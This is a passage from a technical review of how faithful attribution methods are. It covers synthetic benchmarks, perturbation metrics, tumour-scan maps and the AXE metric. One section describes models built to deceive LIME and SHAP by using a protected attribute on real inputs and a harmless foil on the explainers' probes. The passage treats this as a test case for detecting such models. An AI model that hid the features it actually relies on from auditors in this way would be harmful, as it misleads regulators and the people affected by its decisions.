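Shah and colleagues found the same problem in images with a single clue. Each image had a digit in one block and a meaningless patch of lines in the other. For networks with 99.99% accuracy, the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all marked both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, these methods marked only the digit. The researchers call the problem feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence lies in other images.

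A smaller example shows how this happens. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label y, which is 1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The network

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

always outputs the right label. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest, whichever number contains the label. Shah and colleagues proved that very wide networks with one hidden layer can behave in this way, in the sense that a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has an equally large gradient at every place where the evidence might appear. Their trained network, with 10,000 hidden units, was 100% accurate and did the same.

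The gradient is correct here, since raising any of the five numbers would raise the output. It shows where evidence would affect the output, but identifying which number produced this particular output requires a different quantity. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns all the credit to the number that contains the label.

On the images, though, integrated gradients also marked the lines, possibly because of the choice of baseline. Every image contains the same lines, so a network could add, say, 2 to its output when it detects them and subtract 2 with a constant. The lines would then make no difference between one image and another, but integrated gradients with a black baseline would still attribute 2 to them, because a black image lacks them. With a baseline that contained the lines, their attribution would be zero.

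Shah and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, which means on inputs that someone has changed slightly in whatever way most confuses the network. These networks were also 99.99% accurate, and their gradients marked the digit and suppressed the lines. The ten-number example again shows why. Consider

g(x) = Σᵢ₌₁⁵ [ReLU(xᵢ − ½) − ReLU(−xᵢ − ½)].

Numbers between −½ and ½ do not affect g, so its gradient is 1 at the number with the label and 0 everywhere else. Like f, g has the right sign on every input. It is also more robust. Changing each number by up to 0.35 can lower f from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which reverses the answer, but can lower g only from 0.5 to 0.15.

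f and g are equally accurate, and the gradient describes each correctly, but only one of the maps matches the mask. Someone testing the gradient would therefore have recommended it only if they had used the adversarially trained network. Robust training does not solve this in general. Kim and colleagues found that it improved the gradient and SmoothGrad under their simple rules, but all methods still did worse under the complex ones.

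Genomics researchers plant motifs, short DNA patterns that a protein recognises, in artificial sequences. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) shows attribution maps from a standard convolutional network with near-perfect test accuracy, trained on motifs for the proteins TAL and GATA. The maps come from a relative of DeepSHAP, integrated gradients, and in silico mutagenesis, which changes one DNA letter at a time and records the effect on the output. All three methods gave noisy maps, and they disagreed even about whether the planted motifs counted for or against the prediction. The comparison covers only five sequences, so it shows that methods can disagree this way when the network is accurate, but not how often they do.

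Yalcin and colleagues found similar disagreement on a well-known real dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Their random forest had an AUC of 0.98, but SHAP and LIME gave different top features for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms.

Genomics researchers have also changed the network instead of the attribution method. *ExplaiNN*, a neural network for DNA sequences, replaces the usual ReLU in its first layer with an exponential function, because earlier work showed that this makes the layer's filters resemble real motifs more closely. If such a change doesn't affect accuracy, then accuracy doesn't determine how easy a network is to explain.

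### Evidence that is missing from the image

Half of the bird photographs were unaltered, and the correct explanation for these was that the region looked normal. Zhou and colleagues found that the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They suggest that a network predicts the negative class by default unless it detects the watermark.

LIME has particular difficulty with images that have no watermark. It switches off pieces of the image, which can hide a watermark but can't create one, so it never tests the change that would matter most. Any effects it does find come from elsewhere, and because the score is a share of the map's total, they can account for all of that total however small they are.

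SHAP compares the image with reference images, and Zhou and colleagues used the entire test set as the reference. About half of those images had the alteration. Suppose the network's output is w when the watermark is present and 0 when it is absent. The average over the reference images is then w/2, so the watermark's region gets equally large credit whether the watermark is present (w − w/2 = w/2) or absent (0 − w/2 = −w/2). This effect may be partly why SHAP did best, and it would disappear if no reference image had a watermark. A user who doesn't know which artefact to look for can't check whether the reference images contain it.

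### Noisy gradients and coarse maps

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient can jump when the input crosses from one piece to the next. Neighbouring pixels can then get very different scores for no reason a person could recognise. SmoothGrad averages out these jumps and produces cleaner maps, but Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether a correct map should be smooth, and SmoothGrad was among the weakest methods on the letters and boxes. Shah and colleagues tested whether the noise might be left over from the random initial weights. On four sets of ordinary images, the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them, so the initial weights probably contribute little to the noise.

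Class activation maps have the opposite fault because their grids are coarse. One cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 1,024 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, more than the area of a small shape. Domeniconi and colleagues note that earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 × 56, but their maps are noisier and less specific to the class. To address this, they propose RefineCAM, which multiplies the maps of all layers from the chosen one upwards. A pixel keeps a high score only if every layer gives it one, so evidence that any one layer misses is lost.

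They tested the remedy on photographs, using a composite quality score they chose because it agreed best with the masks of their synthetic shapes. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplying the maps raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 and from 0.47 to 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. On Swin-Tiny, the only transformer, it lowered the score from 0.15 to 0.07. Scores varied a lot from image to image, but four of the five class activation methods got worse on the transformer, so a technique developed on convolutional networks may not work on transformers.

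Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, reports results on a very simple synthetic benchmark. One class of images contains only smoothed noise, and the other also contains circles at the top left or the bottom right. The average IoU with the circles was 10.4% for CAM and 30.7% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM reproduces CAM on networks where both can be used, so the gap probably comes from the choice of layer or network. Murtaza doesn't report the classifier's accuracy, so the low scores could reflect a poor classifier as well as poor maps. Coarse map grids would also lower the scores, as would a classifier that needs only part of a circle.

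Murtaza's own method reached 91.4%. It trains a pair of networks to turn an image with circles into a plausible image without them, and back again, and it marks whatever has to change. It must remove the entire circle, so its maps cover the entire circle. Because the method doesn't explain a classifier, its score doesn't depend on any classifier's accuracy.

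## Testing attributions on real data, where nothing was planted

A photograph or scan comes with a label, and sometimes with an expert's outline of the object, but nobody chose which pixels would determine the label. The single-cue argument doesn't apply, because anything in the image may help to predict the class. High accuracy therefore shows only that the network found something useful. The outline marks where a person would look, so it doesn't show which pixels the network used.

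### Brain tumours that the maps miss

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumours. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so the training data never included the test patients. The network's accuracy was 93.6%, but the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour in only 27.2% of slices (the pointing-game score), and the tumour received 11.2% of the map's total score. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was 94.9% and the pointing-game score was 7.1%.

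They also trained a second network with the extra objective that the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped slice should match the map of the original slice after the same flip or crop. This training did not use the outlines. The second network's accuracy was 94.9% and its pointing-game score was 36.0%, but for pituitary tumours the figures were 94.3% and 12.7%.

One possible explanation is that the network uses the tumour but Grad-CAM misplaces the evidence. The slices are 384 pixels wide and the layer Grad-CAM uses has a 12 × 12 grid, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. The map's peak could easily fall just outside a small tumour.

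The other possibility is that Grad-CAM is right and the network uses something other than the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers predicted the tumour type in this dataset from non-tumour cues, including anatomy and how the slices were selected. For instance, the pituitary gland sits at the base of the brain, so a slice showing a pituitary tumour also shows structures that a slice nearer the top would not.

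Both explanations fit the high accuracy and low pointing-game score, and Akter and colleagues don't try to decide between them. The makers of a good synthetic benchmark could have ruled out the second explanation in advance.

A control network would help. Someone could blank out the tumours, outline included, and train a second network on what remains. Let p* be the best accuracy possible without the tumour, and let s be the share of slices on which the original network's answer depends on the tumour. The answers that don't depend on it can be right on at most a share p* of all slices, so

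accuracy ≤ s + p*, and therefore s ≥ accuracy − p*.

If the best accuracy without the tumour were 80%, the original network would have to use the tumour on at least 13.6% of slices. If it were 93.6%, the accuracy would be no evidence that the network uses the tumour. This bound is weaker than the one for photographs with random labels, because a real cue may be perfect on some slices and useless on others, and a network can rely on it where it works. The true p* may also be higher than the control network's accuracy, since a better control network might exist.

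### Removing and restoring pixels

Without a ground-truth mask, most researchers use a perturbation metric. Deletion removes pixels from highest attribution to lowest and records the network's probability for the class as it does so. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score for each is the area under the probability curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion if the map is faithful.

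Sensitivity-n ignores the order. It replaces n randomly chosen features with baseline values, records how much the output drops, and repeats this for many random sets S. The score is the correlation between the drops and the summed attributions of the removed features:

corr over S of [ f(x) − f(x without S), Σ_{i∈S} sᵢ ]

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives this formula for faithfulness correlation, a closely related measure, and notes that it requires the drops to vary. When either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing just one never changes it, so the score for n = 1 is undefined. For a linear network, integrated gradients gets a correlation of 1 if it uses the same baseline as the metric, because the attributions of the removed features then add up to the drop. It would usually score lower with another baseline,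 though neither choice is a mistake.

Good perturbation scores don't prove that an attribution is faithful, though researchers often read them that way. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports deletion areas of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for a random control, and insertion areas of 0.888 and 0.605. It concludes that the network relies on the highlighted region as evidence. But deletion guided by a Grad-CAM map removes a whole patch of the picture at once, while a random map, if it scatters its pixels, leaves much of the hand recognisable for longer. A patch drawn over the hand by someone who had never seen the network might score just as well. A fairer control is a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture, which Han and Kim used for the heart.

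Akter and colleagues used insertion and deletion together with IROF, which divides the image into segments and removes them in order of their average attribution. A higher IROF is better. These are the results for their first network:

| Tumour type | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | IROF (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Glioma | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
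| Pituitary | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| All | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The maps for pituitary tumours score best on deletion and IROF but worst on insertion. The deletion result could support the view that the network uses something outside these tumours, but the pattern would also arise if the network tended to label damaged scans as meningiomas. The predicted probability would then stay high for meningioma and low for pituitary tumour whichever pixels were missing, even if the maps were worthless. Scoring random maps on the same scans would help to separate these possibilities.

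The metrics also gave mixed results for the second network. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and IROF stayed at 0.57. Akter and colleagues conclude that better agreement with the tumour outlines is not evidence of greater faithfulness.

### Perturbation scores against a known answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues built their colour-counting network by hand, so they knew which evidence it used and could check perturbation metrics against it. They ranked attribution methods by each metric and by agreement with that evidence, then computed the rank correlation between the two. They did this with and without the network's extra channels that react to unfamiliar colours.

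| Metric | With reaction to unfamiliar colours | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

When the network reacted to unfamiliar colours, the insertion ranking was practically unrelated to the truth. Replacing a pixel gave it a colour the network wasn't built for, and the output changed because of the new colour, not because the original pixel mattered. Blanking out part of a photograph causes the same problem in trained networks. How strongly trained networks react is unknown, and the researchers chose the reaction in the built network, so the figures in the middle column don't predict the size of the error elsewhere.

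Even without the disturbance, the correlation for insertion was only 0.42. Softmax may be part of the reason. If the winning colour has 400 pixels and the runner-up 300, the winner's probability stays above 99.9% until deletion has cut the lead to about seven pixels. A metric that follows the probability therefore gives nearly the same result for the first 90 or so deletions whether they remove the right pixels or the background.

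One remedy is to remove the highest-scoring pixels from every training image and retrain the network, so that it learns from damaged images. If the map is faithful, accuracy should then fall sharply. Zhou and colleagues object that the retrained network may switch to other evidence. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both give away the label and the original network uses only x₁. A correct map scores x₁ highest, so the test removes it. The retrained network learns x₂ instead and loses no accuracy, so the correct map fails the test. Retraining measures whether the remaining data contain enough information to predict the label, not which features the original network used.

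### Masks and perturbation scores favour different classes

On synthetic time series, researchers can compute both kinds of score for the same map. Baer and colleagues did so for the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion. Class 1 was the one with the longer or higher pattern. Their perturbation metric, the degradation score, compares two orders of removal:

DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (p_low,ᵢ − p_high,ᵢ)

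Here p_low,ᵢ is the probability of the predicted class after removing the i lowest-scoring steps, p_high,ᵢ is that probability after removing the i highest-scoring steps, and m is the number of steps removed. A positive score means the steps the map marks matter more than the others.

Agreement with the mask was better for class 1 in seven of eight datasets, while the degradation score was better for class 0 in six of eight. When they compared the two scores series by series, the average rank correlation within each class of each dataset ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. The replacement value also mattered. These are the results for integrated gradients on their ResNet, for pulses that differ in length:

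| Score | Short pulse (class 0) | Long pulse (class 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the mask (normalised AUC-PR) | 0.226 | 0.313 |
| Degradation score, steps replaced with noise | 0.146 | 0.086 |
| Degradation score, steps replaced with zeros | 0.078 | 0.353 |

Replacing the steps with noise makes the maps look better for short pulses, and replacing them with zeros makes the same maps look much better for long pulses.

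Baer and colleagues argue that their networks' high accuracy rules out a bias towards one class, so the differences must come from the attribution methods or the perturbation. But high accuracy can't rule out this bias, because a network can classify both classes correctly by detecting only the long pulse and assigning everything else to the other class. Removing the same number of steps could then affect the two classes differently, however good the maps are.

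They also acknowledge that a good map need not cover the whole window. A network may recognise a change of level from the moment the change begins, and a faithful map would then score poorly against the mask. A disagreement between the two scores doesn't show which one is wrong, because the mask score depends on the network using the whole pattern, and the degradation score depends on it reacting sensibly to series with missing steps.

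### Choosing a metric with the help of masks

Domeniconi and colleagues ranked several metrics by how strongly they correlated with how closely attribution maps matched the masks of their pasted shapes. Their own metric, ARCC, ranked first, and they then used it on ordinary photographs.

ARCC is a repair of an older composite, ADCC, which combines three quantities. Average Drop dims each pixel according to its attribution and measures how much the network's confidence falls. Complexity is the share of the image that the map marks. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the dimmed image. ADCC is their harmonic mean, with the first two turned round so that higher is better:

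ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop)]

A worthless method can score well on ADCC. Suppose it always returns 0.5 for every pixel, except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, so that rescaling doesn't change the map. Multiplying an image by this map dims it to about half brightness. The method returns the same map for the dimmed image, so its coherency is 1. Its complexity is about 0.5. If the network still recognises the picture at half brightness, the drop in confidence is close to 0, and ADCC is about 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75.

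ARCC replaces Average Drop with ROAD, which removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, both most important first and least important first, and compares the effects, much like the degradation score. ROAD fills in the removed pixels by blending them with their surroundings, so the images look less unnatural. A constant map gives no meaningful order, so its ROAD score is near zero. ARCC is a harmonic mean, so one score near zero makes the result near zero too. On 1,000 photographs and four networks, the constant map scored about as well as genuine methods on ADCC but badly on ARCC.

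This is their best evidence, because a constant map carries no information about any network, however accurate the network is. The correlation with the masks is weaker evidence, because it assumes that a network with 99% accuracy uses the shape. They also checked the metrics on FunnyBirds, where much of the reference comes from removing parts of the bird. ARCC and ROAD did about equally well there, and Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets.

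ROAD misses one kind of change that ARCC detects. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power ⅛, which spreads the highlighted area without changing the order of the pixels, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. Whether the lower ARCC score is correct depends on whether the network uses the wider area, which nobody knows for photographs.

### Evaluating explanations without a reference

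Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, hold that evaluators should give up both masks and perturbation. They propose three principles for any score of an explanation:

- Local contextualisation: the best explanation should be able to differ from one input to another.
- Model relativism: it should be able to differ from one model to another.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

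Using a fixed mask for each image violates model relativism, the principle that an evaluation should depend on the model being explained. Perturbation metrics violate on-manifold evaluation because the changed inputs can be unlike real data. Rawal and colleagues also show that, for any metric based on synthetic changes around an input, one can define an attribution method that is optimal for that metric. If the metric uses squared error and random noise, that method is essentially LIME.

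Their alternative, AXE, asks whether the features that an explanation marks are enough to predict the model's output. It works as follows:

1. For one input, take the n features with the largest absolute scores.
2. Reduce every input in the dataset to those n features.
3. Find the k inputs that are closest to the chosen one on those features.
4. Predict the model's output for the chosen input from its outputs for these k neighbours.
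5. Repeat this for every input, each time with the features that its own explanation marks. The AXE score is the share of correct predictions.

The evaluator must exclude each input from its own neighbours, although this isn't explicit in the published steps. Otherwise, with k = 1, almost every explanation would look perfect. Repeating the procedure for every n and taking the area under the resulting curve removes the need to choose n.

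In their worked example, the data form four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever X₁ is positive. For the input (2, 2), neighbours with a similar X₁ all have output 1, so an explanation that marks X₁ scores about 1. Neighbours with a similar X₂ come equally from the clusters on the left and right, so an explanation that marks X₂ scores about 0.5. A perturbation metric, PGI, adds random noise to the marked feature and measures how much the output changes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would push X₁ below zero about three times in 100,000, so PGI would be practically zero for both explanations. Larger noise reveals the difference but creates points far from the data. This problem is worst for models that output only 0 or 1, since a probability would usually change a little even with small noise.

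The score for a single prediction is coarse. For one diabetes prediction, with n = 4 and k = 5 neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. The scores for SHAP and integrated gradients differ by only one neighbour.

### Models built to hide what they use

The main test of AXE, a metric for rating explanations, uses models that earlier researchers built to deceive LIME and SHAP. These models decide by a protected attribute, such as race or sex, on real inputs, but use a harmless feature, the foil, on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The explanations therefore show the foil as most important. Rawal and colleagues tested ten such cases on credit and criminal-justice data. A good metric should rate an explanation that names the protected attribute above one that names a foil.

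AXE scored the protected attribute above the foil in all ten cases. PGI failed to do so in three, and PGU, which perturbs the features an explanation calls unimportant, failed in seven. In one of the credit models, PGI gave 0.032 to the protected attribute and 0.148 to the foil, while AXE gave 1.000 and 0.680. The count of three understates PGI's errors, because in one case that it passed, it gave the protected attribute 0.006 and features that were neither protected nor foils an average of 0.067.

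*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents the same ten tests as a result about Rashomon sets. On real data, the deceptive models use the same feature as the openly discriminatory one and give nearly the same outputs, so all of them should receive the same explanation, and with AXE they do.

AXE also has trouble with models whose outputs are equal. It uses only the inputs, the model's outputs and the explanation, so if two models give the same outputs for different reasons, it must give a particular explanation the same score for both. In the model wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, where x₁ and x₂ both equal the label, an explanation that marks x₁ scores 100% for every w, including w = 0, where the model ignores x₁. Rawal and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation when they write that AXE can distinguish models in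 a Rashomon set that make different predictions.

A perfectly accurate network's outputs are the labels, so AXE measures how well the marked features predict the label. It would give the same features the same score for any other perfect network, which makes it a test against the ground truth in the data. The fairwashing tests avoid this problem because the protected attribute alone determines the output and the foils are only loosely related to it.

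Rawal and colleagues can reply that AXE does what they designed it to do. They cite user studies suggesting that a useful explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour. For that purpose, x₁ and x₂ are equally good. That won't satisfy a regulator who needs to know whether a lender uses race or a postcode that tracks it. AXE also has trouble with features that matter only in combination, because each feature in an XOR pair looks like noise when tested alone (n = 1). So far the group has restricted AXE to tabular data and yes-or-no outputs. In images with shapes at random positions, it would need many examples with a similar shape in the same place for the neighbours to be informative.

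### Signals the user doesn't know about

Developers often want attribution maps because they don't know what a network has learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the maps in that situation on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

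They didn't rely on accuracy to show that a network had learned the signal. Instead they took images without it that the network placed in other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the answer switched to the class j that had carried the signal in training:

spurious score = P[f(x with signal) = j, given f(x) ≠ j]

A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. Because the score comes from an intervention, it can distinguish two networks with equal accuracy, but computing it requires knowing the signal.

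They then compared maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation in three situations:

- With spurious networks and images that contained the signal, the maps marked the tag and the stripes but did worse on the blur.
- With images that lacked the signal, which is all that an unsuspecting user might have, the maps did not conclusively reveal which network was spurious.
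- With normal networks and images that contained the signal, the maps could still mark it, so a user might blame a network that doesn't rely on it.

In the second situation, the methods may not be at fault. If the tag is absent and the network relies on the bones, a faithful map shows the bones, and the problem is that the user has the wrong images. The third situation looks worse, but a spurious score below 0.1 shows only that the signal seldom changes the network's answer. The signal may still change the probability, which is what many methods explain.

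Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, while others saw another kind of explanation or only the predictions. No explanation helped participants notice the problem if they knew nothing of a possible signal. Among those who did know, only a method that tests for named concepts helped, and only when the signal was visible.

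*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals. Like Adebayo and colleagues' work, it studies explanations from spurious and non-spurious models. This works for research, but a developer with one suspicious network usually has no clean copy to compare it with.

### Rehearsing on a network with a known answer

Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before anyone interprets the real network. For the brain scans, this would roughly mean reassigning the tumour labels at random and adding an artefact that follows the new labels, such as a small mark in a corner. The analyst would train a network of the same design until its accuracy is far above what it could reach without the mark, then run the planned attribution method with the same settings and see whether it highlights the corner. Accuracy is useful evidence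 in the dry run because the random labels set a known limit on what a network could achieve without the mark, whereas the limit for the real network is unknown.

A method that misses the planted mark has failed on a network similar to the one of interest, which is a good reason not to use it there. Finding the mark is weaker evidence in the method's favour, because the artefact in the real data may be fainter or more spread out, and the bird experiments showed that a method can find one kind of alteration and miss another. Running several rehearsals with different artefacts, including faint ones, covers more cases but not all.

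Zhou and colleagues also advise anyone who proposes a new metric for natural data to calibrate it first on data with a known answer. For developers who already suspect a particular artefact, they suggest showing the network pairs of images with and without it and comparing the outputs, a more direct test that needs no attribution map. To check for a suspected signal with attribution maps, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the signal and computing the maps for the class associated with it. Akter and colleagues ask researchers to report agreement with an outline and perturbation results separately, and to publish any disagreement between them instead of a single favourable figure.

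### Whether synthetic rankings carry over

There is little evidence that the best method on a synthetic benchmark is also the best on real data. Zhang, Li and colleagues applied the methods they had tested on synthetic data to VGG16, a network trained on ordinary photographs, and saw the same behaviour when they inspected the results by eye. DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and integrated gradients marked different objects depending on its baseline. They remark that nobody can be sure which pixels VGG16 uses, so the comparison confirms these behaviours but cannot confirm which method is most accurate.

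Domeniconi and colleagues reported that their refined maps improved ARCC on photographs, but they had selected ARCC using synthetic masks. A flaw in the masks could therefore affect both the selection and its apparent confirmation.

Rendered images offer a partial check for networks trained on photographs. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) describes artificial traffic signs with exact masks and considers a ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German signs. The paper's pixel ratio is relevance mass accuracy computed from the positive scores only. As with the tumours, a low ratio could mean a bad map or a network that uses the background. Training one network on signs whose backgrounds match the class and another on signs with unrelated backgrounds would show whether the ratio differs between them. Clark and colleagues made a similar comparison with watermarks on cats and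 dogs, and the maps hardly differed.

Separate studies agree most closely that attribution methods are unreliable for signals people can't easily see. Adebayo and colleagues found this with X-rays and dog images, and Zhou and colleagues found it with bird images. The two groups used different images, networks and scores, so the weakness probably isn't limited to one benchmark, but both planted the signals themselves.

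Some faults also carry over to real data because they follow from how a method computes its scores. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, whether the image is an X-ray or a drawing of boxes. But a ranking of methods also depends on the network, the baseline and the kind of evidence, and changing any of these already changes the ranking within the synthetic benchmarks.
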